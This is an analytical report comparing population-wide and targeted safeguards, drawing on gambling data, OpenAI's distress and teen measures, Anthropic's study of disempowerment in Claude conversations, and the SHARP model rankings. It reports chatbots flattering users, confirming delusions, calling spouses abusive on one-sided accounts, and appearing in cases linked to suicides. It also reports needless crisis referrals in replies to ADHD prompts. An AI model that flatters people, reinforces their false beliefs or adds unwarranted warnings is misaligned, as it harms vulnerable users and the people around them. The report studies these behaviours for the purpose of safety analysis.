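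The result therefore depends heavily on the 0.13 weight, and there is reason to doubt that weight. In another Victorian survey, only 29.2% of low-risk gamblers reported any harm on the ten-item checklist. If low-risk gamblers lose 0.13 on average and only those 29.2% are harmed, each of them loses about 0.45, as much as a problem gambler. Either the checklist misses a lot of harm or the weight is too high.

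Browne and Rockloff concede that stigma and question framing may inflate ratings of mild harm, and that nobody had yet subtracted the benefits of gambling. They argue that the bias would have to be very large to change their conclusion. Blackman and colleagues' figures support this, since the loss per low-risk gambler would have to be overstated threefold for the low-risk and problem groups to have equal total harm. In the British illustration, though, the totals would be equal if the true loss were 0.083, about a third lower than 0.13. Critics have a weaker case if they dismiss mild harms altogether. In a survey of 1,742 Victorians, people who reported any of five disputed harms had lower wellbeing and more distress than those who didn't.

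Even if problem gamblers bear most of the harm, a general measure may still be a good way to help them. Norway banned gambling machines from accepting banknotes in 2006. According to *Gambling consumption and harm*, young people who gambled a little, a moderate amount or a lot all gambled less often afterwards.

### Better prediction, side effects and inequality

Doctors now combine several risk factors into one estimate of a patient's risk. This should help the high-risk strategy, because better prediction raises *R* in the formula. If a new test identified 5% of people with 30 times everyone else's risk, instead of 10 times, that group's share of cases would rise from 34% to 61%.

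Smoking is a single risk factor that can identify almost everyone who dies of lung cancer. Marmot (2001), in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, reports that 95% of the lung cancer deaths in a study of British civil servants were among smokers. Most smokers still didn't die of lung cancer, and smoking status didn't show which of them would. This example only partly answers Rose, because smokers were a large part of the population, so a campaign aimed at all of them is close to a population strategy.

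Evidence on heart disease has tended to support Rose. *Comparing primary prevention with secondary prevention to explain decreasing Coronary Heart Disease* estimates that Ireland had about 2,530 fewer deaths in 2000 than it would have had if smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure had stayed at their 1985 levels. Reductions among people without diagnosed heart disease prevented more than twice as many of these deaths as reductions among patients. But people without a diagnosis can still be at high risk, so this comparison doesn't cleanly separate Rose's two strategies.

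A different objection is that prevention burdens many people who gain nothing. *The Strategy of Preventive Medicine*, an article in the newsletter Trust the Evidence, cites a pooled analysis in which 138 people without heart disease had to take statins, which lower cholesterol, for five years to prevent one death, or about 1.45 deaths prevented per 1,000 people a year. If a drug had that benefit and clofibrate's rate of fatal complications, the complications would cancel about two thirds of the benefit, before counting milder side effects or the nuisance of daily pills.

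The newsletter uses statins to show the limits of treating individuals, but Stephen John's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* classes their routine prescription as a population strategy. The more widely doctors prescribe a drug, the less it resembles a targeted measure. John also recalls an epidemiologist who praised Rose's reasoning in a talk, then complained that a friend had been fined for driving just over 80 on the motorway and asked why the police didn't go after boy-racers instead. John suspects that such reactions reflect a real moral reason to help people at the greatest risk, which can conflict with doing the most good overall.

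Researchers also disagree about which strategy is better for poor people. Doyle, Furey and Flowers (2006) argue that population measures have changed social norms in ways that benefit the most deprived. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* likewise favors laws and taxes that change everyone's exposure, such as Denmark's ban on industrial trans fats. People benefit from such a ban without having to attend a clinic or follow advice, whereas screening tends to reach the people who need it least.

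A general measure that relies on advice can have the same problem. In an invented example, a disease affects 4% of poor people and 2% of rich people. If a health campaign cuts the rates to 3.5% and 1%, both groups benefit, but the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 2.5. If a ban cuts both rates by a quarter, to 3% and 1.5%, the gap shrinks to 1.5 points, though poor people are still twice as likely to get the disease.

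## ChatGPT's safeguards for users in distress and for teenagers

The share-of-cases formula from preventive medicine depends on how large the high-risk group is and how much higher its risk is. OpenAI has estimated the size of several such groups among ChatGPT's users. The choice between general and targeted safeguards also depends on their relative risk, which is much harder to estimate.

### How many users show signs of distress

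The table shows estimates from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The last three columns show how much an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model at the time, improved its responses.

| Possible sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired responses, real traffic | Fall in undesired responses, hard cases rated by clinicians | Score on automated tests |
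|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 800 million users. Of these, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people a week, and 0.07% would be 560,000. The groups overlap because some people show more than one sign.

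The shares of messages are smaller than the shares of users because one such conversation in a week is enough for a user to count, even if all their other messages are about something else. If users with heightened attachment send as many messages as anyone else, they would send 0.15% of all messages. The 0.03% of messages that show signs of attachment would then be about one in five of theirs. The suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

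The same share of users show attachment to ChatGPT as show suicidal intent, but attachment appears in a smaller share of messages. Neither share measures harm. Weekly figures also leave out people whose crises come in other weeks, so the number of people affected over a year will be higher.

OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can change the numbers a lot. It expects the estimates to change as its methods improve, and later figures may not be comparable with these.

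### Fewer undesired responses may not mean less harm

OpenAI's main claim was that responses falling short of its standards had become 65–80% less common. This would mean 65–80% less harm only if every such response did equal harm. In an invented example, 90 of 100 undesired responses do 1 unit of harm each, perhaps by leaving out a helpline number, and the other 10 do 50 units each, for a total of 590. OpenAI's figures would show a 65% improvement whether an update removed 65 of the mild responses, which would cut total harm by 11%, or all 10 grave ones and 55 mild ones, which would cut it by 94%.

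The size of the improvement also depends on who measures it and how. For psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell by 89% on the automated tests, from 73% to 8%, but by 65% in real traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the new tests were built around cases that existing models handled badly. The old model was therefore bound to score poorly on them, and its error rate is a poor guide to how often it failed in ordinary use.

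The clinicians found smaller improvements, but they compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, whereas the baseline for the other two measures was the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The clinicians also agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time. None of the three measures covers what happened to users afterward.

### Could so few users suffer most of the harm?

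The 0.15% of users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent would account for most cases of a given harm only if their risk were more than about 666 times everyone else's, because there are about 666 other users for each of them. At 100 times the risk they would account for 13% of cases, and at 1,000 times, 60%. If the three groups in the table didn't overlap, together they would make up 0.37% of users and would account for most cases only if their risk were more than about 269 times everyone else's.

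Such a ratio is possible only for rare harms, because nobody's risk can be higher than 100%. If more than about 1 in 666 of the other users suffers the harm, the 0.15% can't account for most of the cases, even if every one of them suffers it too. Common harms, such as wasted evenings or bad advice about a job, therefore can't fall mainly on so small a group, but suicide is rare enough that it could.

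The group can also suffer most of the total harm without having most of the cases. If its members are 20 times as likely to be harmed as other users, and their harm is on average 40 times as bad, they suffer 800 times as much harm per person, which is more than the 666 times needed.

Some evidence suggests that harm is concentrated among isolated people who use chatbots heavily. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy use to loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence. These results came mainly from the most isolated participants. The paper gives several reasons why such people may be at higher risk. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, socially anxious people may prefer a companion that can't reject them, and lonely people tend to have more and longer chats.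 If the chatbot agrees with a false belief, the user may return with more confidence in it, and the chatbot then agrees again.

To test this loop, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. But both sides were language models, so the result is evidence about how chatbots respond, not how people do. The OpenAI and MIT findings have a different weakness, which is that loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more.

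Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, avoided that problem with a randomized trial. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. Their well-being dipped straight after the chat, but at follow-up it was no different from the control group's.

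This is reassuring about ordinary advice, but not about people in crisis, whom the researchers left out of the trial for ethical reasons. The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than using none. And an average over 2,302 people could easily hide severe harm to a few. If 0.15% of them, three or four people, each lost all 10 points on a 10-point well-being scale, the average would fall by only 0.015 points.

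The trial also shows that a problem can look much larger when researchers count people instead of messages. Potentially harmful advice appeared in 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages, but without the researchers' filter, 22 participants (0.96%) would have received at least one of these messages.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, also point out that an average can hide a harmed subgroup, but add that a poorly designed search through subgroups can produce false findings. Their main concern is a more widespread harm, that over many chats people might gradually become less willing to consider other views or to trust their own judgment, even though no single response was clearly wrong. They present this as a risk to investigate and don't claim that it has happened. If it is common, it strengthens the case for general measures, as Rose's figures did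 for heart disease.

Some of the people who come to serious harm may also show no warning signs at first. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the Human Line Project, a Canadian organization that has collected almost 450 accounts of people who became delusional while using chatbots. Its founder says only about 5% of these conversations began with someone seeking therapy. In separate interviews with nine people who had experienced such delusions, more than half had started using chatbots mainly for practical tasks and work. There are also reports of such delusions in people with no earlier mental illness. The project relies on people who choose to come forward, so its cases may not be typical. But a safeguard triggered only when users sought mental health support would have missed most of them at the start.

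### Making the chatbot less flattering for everyone

A general measure doesn't have to identify particular users. OpenAI's main general measure has been to reduce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users too readily, for which GPT-4o was notorious. OpenAI claims that GPT-5 is more than two thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' summary of an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report.

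The same report links long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. It associates GPT-4o with several of these cases, although other models were involved in some. People have filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. These links don't prove that the chatbot caused the deaths, because about a million users a week show signs of suicidal intent and some of them would have died whatever software they used.

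These cases involve very few people but could add substantially to total harm. A count of users would also leave out the other people who died in the murder-suicide and the shooting.

Many users valued the qualities that OpenAI was trying to remove. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. Some had become attached to the model. When OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o again, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were protesting, partly because they found its successor cold. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but software developers could still build it into their own products.

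By then, retiring GPT-4o would have had little effect on most users. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which would be roughly 900,000 people if ChatGPT had 900 million users. If GPT-4o was harming the people most attached to it, they had the most to gain from its removal, but they were also the most likely to be hurt by losing it. Comparing the two effects would have required following these users after February.

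OpenAI also says it added controls for warmth and enthusiasm to later models because of feedback from people who liked GPT-4o. The controls make the change less unpleasant for most people, but some of the users it was meant to protect may turn the warmth up.

### Safeguards for a few conversations

OpenAI has also added several targeted measures. One reroutes sensitive conversations from other models to a safer one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes another, the safety summary, which is a short note about something worrying in an earlier chat. A request that looks harmless today may look different if the user talked about suicide yesterday. A separate model writes the notes. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

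In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. These numbers are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. For example, OpenAI reports a 50% improvement for suicide and self-harm cases within one long conversation. That would mean a third fewer failures if safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, but three quarters fewer if they rose from 60% to 90%.

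The summaries seem to do little harm to other users. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between responses written with the summaries and those written without them in everyday chats. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken note about someone's suicidal thoughts could affect how ChatGPT responds to them later.

A third targeted measure, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, lets an adult user name one other adult as a trusted contact. That person has a week to accept. If automated monitoring finds signs of a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they judge the risk serious, the contact gets a message. According to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, the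 message contains none of the conversation, and OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour.

The feature helps only people who sign up for it. Rose found that the people who come forward for screening are often those least at risk, and the same could easily be true of the people who sign up for this feature. If much of the harm falls on the most isolated users, many of the people harmed may have nobody to name as a contact.

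### Tests of newer models

Tests suggest that newer models handle these conversations better, though they still make mistakes. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was much safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, also found progress in GPT-5.6 Sol, which went along with apparent delusions less often and did less to make users dependent on it.

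Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested several companies' chatbots under the same conditions. They had a language model play six people in suicidal crisis, from teenagers to an elderly person, in 960 conversations of 20 turns. They used another model to check for nine kinds of harmful chatbot behavior, such as denying the user's risk or glorifying suicide.

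GPT-5.5 was among the safer chatbots, averaging 2.1 red flags per conversation, compared with 12.0 for Grok 4.3 and 15.1 for the companion apps, Character.AI and Replika. But 48.3% of GPT-5.5's conversations contained at least one red flag.

The gap between models depends on how red flags are counted. Claude Sonnet 5 had a red flag in 46.7% of its conversations, almost as many as GPT-5.5, but it averaged 1.4 red flags per conversation, a third fewer than GPT-5.5. Neither figure measures harm, because no real people took part and a mild lapse counts as much as a dangerous instruction. Six experts approved the definitions, but GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, applied them to the conversations.

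OpenAI's figures look much better. It says that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Part of the difference arises because OpenAI counted responses instead of conversations. If failures are independent, a 1% failure rate per response means that about 18% of conversations with 20 responses will contain at least one failure, and a 14% rate means that about 95% will. Liao and colleagues may also have applied a stricter standard or used harder conversations.

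### What false alarms do to a targeted measure

Rerouting, safety summaries and trusted contacts all depend on a detector, and detectors struggle with rare events. As an illustration, suppose that 0.15% of users are in danger, and that a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. For every million users, the results would be:

| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
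| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users are in danger, so about 12% of the flags are correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% could raise that share to 57%, but a detector that strict would probably miss more people in danger. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

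False positives also inflate estimates of how many people are in danger if a company counts flags without correcting for them. In this example, the detector flags 1.1% of users, more than seven times the true share.

A detector can be worth having even if most of the people it flags are not in danger. This one produces about 7.4 false positives for each person it correctly finds, so it reduces total harm if the average benefit to a person in danger is more than 7.4 times the average harm of a false alarm. This condition is easy to meet when the response is a kind message and a helpline number. But if every correct flag helps someone and every false alarm harms someone, a headcount gives 1,350 people helped and 9,985 made worse off, and the safeguard looks like a mistake.

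The test is harder to pass when the response is more drastic, such as locking an account or contacting a relative, so there is good reason to have humans review the flags first. Suppose reviewers dismiss 95% of the false alarms and keep 90% of the true ones. About 71% of the remaining alerts would be correct, but the system would miss 285 of the 1,500 people in danger instead of 150. Reviewing every flag among 800 million users would mean about 9 million reviews a week. A small team could do this only if the detector flagged far fewer people or covered only those who had signed up, as Trusted Contact does.

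### Teenagers

Teenagers are a much larger group than users in crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT, launched that August, for users aged 13 to 17. This version limits sensitive content, encourages breaks and can alert parents who have linked their account to their child's in certain high-risk situations. OpenAI turns it on for anyone who gives an age in that range and anyone its system estimates to be under 18. The content limits are targeted in that they are aimed at teenagers rather than all users, but they are general within that group, since they apply to a student who asks only about algebra as well as to one in danger.

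In October 2026 OpenAI published its first figures on how teenagers use ChatGPT. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours straight. With an estimated 100 million under-age weekly users, that group could still include nearly 2 million people.

The average can be low even if a few teenagers use ChatGPT very heavily. If 2% of teenagers spent four hours a day on it, they would add 4.8 minutes to the average, which would be almost a third of the total if the average was 15 minutes. More time on ChatGPT doesn't necessarily mean more harm. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026), a Greek news report on the same figures, adds that more than 80% of those with sessions over three hours had made at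 least one request related to learning. But a teenager could make one such request and still spend hours talking to ChatGPT about something else.

In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of American teenagers said they had received emotional support from a chatbot. Most of them may be fine or even better off, but a safeguard that covered all of them would reach far more people than one for teenagers in crisis.

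OpenAI also reported that teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. Some would have done so anyway, so measuring the reminder's effect would require comparing them with similar users who saw no reminder.

The heaviest users may also see few reminders. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers at the American nonprofit Common Sense Media sent nearly 2,000 prompts and saw only two reminders. None appeared in three-hour sessions split across several chats, which suggests that the reminders depend on the length of a single chat.

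Common Sense Media's most serious finding was that no parent received an alert during its tests. Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as teenagers who talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. OpenAI replied that alerts may not work until about three hours after the accounts are linked, so much of the testing may have ended too early. Common Sense Media said some of the accounts had been linked for longer than that. Without separate results for those accounts, it is hard to know how often alerts fail once active. Even on OpenAI's account, a family that sets up alerts during a crisis may get none for the first few hours.

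The testers did receive alerts on two accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Before the launch of the teen version, two alerts arrived, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, two arrived within an hour of testing on the relevant topics. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a single message. Waiting for a pattern is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but it doesn't protect a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time.

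Common Sense Media also compared responses before and after the launch. Psychiatrists had marked 201 of its prompts as needing a referral for help. The share of responses to these that gave a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share that gave any professional or medical resource fell from 77% to 74%. But the share that encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, and the reviewers thought much of the advice was sound. The model may have changed between the two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused the differences.

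The same testers also found that 27 of the responses to their 30 prompts about ADHD included a crisis referral, though none of the prompts needed one. One unnecessary referral does little harm, but Common Sense Media worries that teenagers who see referrals too often will stop reading them.

In eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, OpenAI accepts that it may sometimes alert parents when there is no real danger, and argues that this is better than staying silent. That is reasonable if a false alarm leads at worst to an awkward conversation. But even a correct alert could be more dangerous than none for someone like one of Common Sense Media's invented teenagers, who had an abusive father and said he would kill her if he found out. A trusted contact avoids this problem because the user chooses who is alerted.

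### Adults mistaken for teenagers

A teenager who gives a false age gets these protections only if OpenAI's system recognizes them as a minor. OpenAI says in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that it uses signals such as how long an account has existed and what time of day someone is active, and that it chooses the safer experience when it isn't sure.

The system sometimes takes minors for adults and adults for minors. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says that it took minors for adults in about 12% of cases. At that rate, it would miss about 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-age users. In Common Sense Media's test, accounts registered to 19-year-olds never switched to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13. The test lasted only seven days, which may be too short for a system that relies partly on patterns of use.

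Suppose the system also mistook 1% of 800 million adults for minors. It would wrongly restrict 8 million adults and correctly identify 88 million minors, so about 92% of the people it classified as minors would be minors. The distress detector in the earlier illustration had almost the same error rates, but only 12% of the people it flagged were in danger. Age prediction does much better because minors make up about a ninth of users in this example, while people in danger make up 0.15%.

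Adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for minors lose access to some content, including sexual, romantic and violent roleplay, until they prove their age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, this can happen even if they gave an adult date of birth when they signed up. They may have to give a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI never receives them. But verification isn't available for every account, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many people are bothered much more by sharing extra personal details than by the additional step.

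Proving age takes little time, even when added up over everyone. If each of the 8 million adults spent five minutes on it, they would lose about 76 years in total, roughly the years of life lost when one teenager dies. Preventing two such deaths would therefore outweigh all the lost time, even if we counted a minute spent taking a selfie as a minute of life lost. The loss of privacy is harder to measure in years of life, and so is the loss to an adult who refuses to show an ID and keeps the restrictions.

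## Severity in Claude conversations, model rankings and incident records

OpenAI's percentages show how many ChatGPT users may be in distress, but not how badly the conversations go. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published a study that measures this, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers graded 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

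The study is about disempowerment, which it defines as the extent to which a person holds false beliefs, makes moral judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation has one of these effects. They divided it into three kinds. Reality distortion potential means Claude could mislead the user about the facts. Value judgment distortion potential means the user leaves moral judgments to Claude, and action distortion potential means the user leaves personal decisions to it, such as what to write to a partner.

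Each kind has four levels. For reality distortion they are:

| Level | What Claude does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects mistakes |
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a small error pass |
| Moderate | Supports a doubtful belief or gives one-sided information |
| Severe | Confirms a delusion or makes information up |

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest. To check the grading, a person made 350 ratings on a separate set of conversations, and more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the person's. This test is lenient, because grading a moderate case as severe still counts as a success. Haiku's filtering also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

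Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as a user in acute crisis. The researchers expected vulnerability to make harm more likely, though it isn't a harm that Claude caused.

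### How much worse a severe conversation has to be

These figures can be used to estimate roughly how much worse a severe case must be than a moderate one for preventing the severe cases to do more good. The severe rate of 0.076% amounts to 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations sampled. The study also analyzes 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. If those are all such cases in the sample, 6,060 of them are moderate.

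Suppose one safeguard would remove all the severe cases and another would remove all the moderate ones. The second would change about 5.3 times as many conversations (6,060 / 1,140), so the first would prevent more total harm only if a severe case is, on average, more than 5.3 times as bad as a moderate one.

| Kind of potential | Moderate or severe conversations | Severe conversations | Break-even severity weight |
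|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 7,200 | 1,140 | 5.3 |
| Value judgment distortion | 7,883 | 150 to 1,140 | 5.9 to 52 |
| Action distortion | 13,172 | 150 to 1,140 | 11 to 87 |

The ranges assume that severe cases of the last two kinds make up between 0.01% and 0.076% of conversations, the limits Sharma and colleagues describe. Mild cases can be compared with severe ones in the same way. For reality distortion, each 1% of conversations graded mild adds about 13 to the break-even weight, so if 2% were mild, a severe case would have to be about 26 times as bad as a mild one to break even.

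The average damage from severe and moderate conversations could be closer than those names suggest, because the levels describe what happens in the conversation. A weight above 5.3 for severe conversations may therefore not be justified. In one severe group, Claude told users that they were right to think that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were secretly watching them. In one moderate group, it treated glances and emoji as proof that somebody loved the user. Most people would probably consider the first more than five times as bad. But in another moderate group, Claude called users' spouses abusive after hearing only one side, and some users planned to leave. Ending a good marriage by mistake could do more damage than many of the severe conversations, especially as the severe level also covers made-up information, which may be trivial.

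Grading errors matter too, because moderate cases are much more common than severe ones. If the model had wrongly graded 5% of the moderate conversations as severe and made no other mistakes, the true counts would be about 820 severe and 6,380 moderate, and the break-even weight would rise from 5.3 to 7.8.

The calculation also assumes that both safeguards work perfectly. Severe cases may be harder to prevent, because users in the reality distortion conversations typically asked Claude to confirm their beliefs and then built on its answers. If one safeguard stopped a third of the severe cases and the other stopped two thirds of the moderate ones, the break-even weight would double to 10.6.

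### Where the risky conversations are

Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with roughly 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate for software development was below 1%, but software made up roughly 40% of all use.

Rose described this pattern in medicine, where a large group at low risk can have many of the cases. Forty percent of the sample is 600,000 conversations, so a rate just under 1% would mean almost 6,000 risky conversations about software. Relationship conversations would have to make up about 5% of all use to produce as many. A targeted safeguard is still better suited to relationship conversations, because about one in 12 of them is risky, compared with fewer than one in 100 conversations about software.

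A company could instead target vulnerable users. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential was more common in conversations where the user seemed more vulnerable, more attached to Claude or more dependent on it. The link may be partly an artifact, since the same model graded both the user's state and the disempowerment potential from the same transcript. Severe vulnerability is also a broad criterion. It appeared in about 5,000 conversations, so even if those included all 1,140 with severe reality distortion potential, the other 77% would not have it.

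### Signs of actual harm

Besides the potential for harm, the researchers looked for signs that a conversation had actually changed what someone believed or did. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. Some of these users had ended relationships, confronted supposed conspirators or lost money. Signs of actual action distortion appeared in 0.018%, or about 270, mostly when users regretted sending a message that Claude had written. The researchers found no signs of actual value judgment distortion.

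These counts rank the problems differently. Action distortion potential was almost twice as common as reality distortion potential, but signs of actual reality distortion were more than twice as common as signs of actual action distortion. This could be because false beliefs are more damaging, or because they are easier to see. Someone who adopts a false belief often says so in the same chat, whereas someone who regrets sending a message has to come back and tell Claude. Sharma and colleagues think both rates of actual distortion are probably too low for this reason.

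Like Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for conversations about suicide, these rates measure neither total harm nor the number of people affected. The researchers couldn't tell which conversations came from the same person. If each affected user had ten such conversations during the week, the 1,140 severe cases would involve only 114 users. But the count also leaves out affected people who never used Claude, such as a husband it called a narcissist.

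User ratings wouldn't reveal these harms. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential were rated positively more often than average. So were those with signs of actual reality distortion, presumably because most of these users still believed what Claude had told them. A company that judged its safeguards by the number of satisfied users could therefore count some of the harm as a benefit.

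### How often rankings of models change

The Claude study can't show how often the choice of measure changes a ranking, because it covers one company's chatbot. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compared 11 language models by their average harm and their worst cases. Each model answered the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three language models, in some cases including those being tested, judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information.

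This gives every answer four harm scores, *h*₁ to *h*₄, between 0 and 1. The researchers combine them into one score, *H*, which is high if any of the four is high, and then convert *H* into what they call log-risk, *L*:

*H* = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)(1 − *h*₄)

*L* = −log(1 − *H*)

An answer with an *H* of 0.5 has a log-risk of 0.69, and one with an *H* of 0.99 has a log-risk of 4.6. The second answer is about twice as bad as the first by *H* and almost seven times as bad by log-risk. Log-risk therefore gives extra weight to the worst answers, much as an exponent above 1 gives extra weight to the poorest people in the poverty formula.

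The main measure in *SHARP* is the tail average (also called conditional value at risk), which is the average log-risk of the worst 5% of a model's answers, or about 45 of the 901. The table compares it with the two ordinary averages for seven of the models.

| Model | Average *H* | Average log-risk | Tail average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.101 | 0.157 | 1.689 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.202 | 0.449 | 3.782 |
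| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.212 | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.405 | 1.209 | 5.286 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.434 | 1.296 | 5.735 |
| Mistral Large | 0.413 | 1.322 | 5.988 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.612 | 2.154 | 8.397 |

Changing the measure makes little difference to the order of the models. The rank correlation between average *H* and the tail average is 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. Of the 55 pairs among the eleven models, only two change places. Average log-risk and the tail average order only one pair differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lower average log-risk, while Gemini 1.5 Pro has the lower tail average. The uncertainty ranges for these two models overlap on both measures, so a different set of prompts might well remove the disagreement.

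Average *H* is the closest measure here to a headcount, because each answer can add at most 1, however bad it is. Average log-risk is closer to total harm. The two measures rank one pair of models differently, DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral Large, and the difference is again well within the uncertainty.

Abhishek and colleagues overstate the differences. Their example of a "decision flip" compares GPT-OSS-120B with DeepSeek-Chat, but these models rank seventh and eighth on both average log-risk and the tail average. They also claim that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, but in their results, any two models whose tail averages differ that much also have average log-risks at least 2.8-fold apart. The choice of judges affects the ranking more than the choice of measure does. Removing either the Claude or the Gemini judge changes the order of three pairs.

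The results look quite different for kinds of harm. Unreliable information has a higher average score than bias in all 11 models, but bias has the higher tail average in nine of them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, unreliable information averages 0.117 and bias 0.100, while the tail averages are 0.663 and 0.737. A developer would therefore start with unreliable information to improve the average answer, but usually with bias to prevent the worst answers. The judges answered different questions for each kind of harm, so a 0.7 for bias may not be as bad as a 0.7 for unreliable information. Even so, choosing between safeguards is more like comparing kinds of harm than ranking models.

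Model rankings probably agree because better training tends to improve both ordinary and extreme answers. Safeguards don't tend to improve both, since a targeted safeguard is meant to change only a few cases. The agreement between model rankings is therefore weak evidence that safeguard rankings would agree.

The figures also suggest that harm becomes more concentrated as models improve. Multiplying the tail average by 5% and dividing by average log-risk gives the share of total log-risk that comes from the worst 5% of answers. This share is about 19% for Llama 3.1 405B, the worst model in the study, and 54% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best. If this pattern holds generally, targeted measures should become more attractive for safer models. But Abhishek and colleagues warn that log-risk is reliable only for ranking answers and doesn't estimate real-world harm, and these shares depend on the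 sizes of the scores as well as their order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the three judges, and a model can score well by refusing to answer.

### Ranking kinds of incident

Unlike prompts and transcripts, which show what could go wrong, incident records cover harm that somebody has reported. *AI Harmonics* ranks nine categories of harm using records from the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI. Over four weeks in 2024, experts made 816 annotations, noting what kind of harm occurred and which group of people suffered it.

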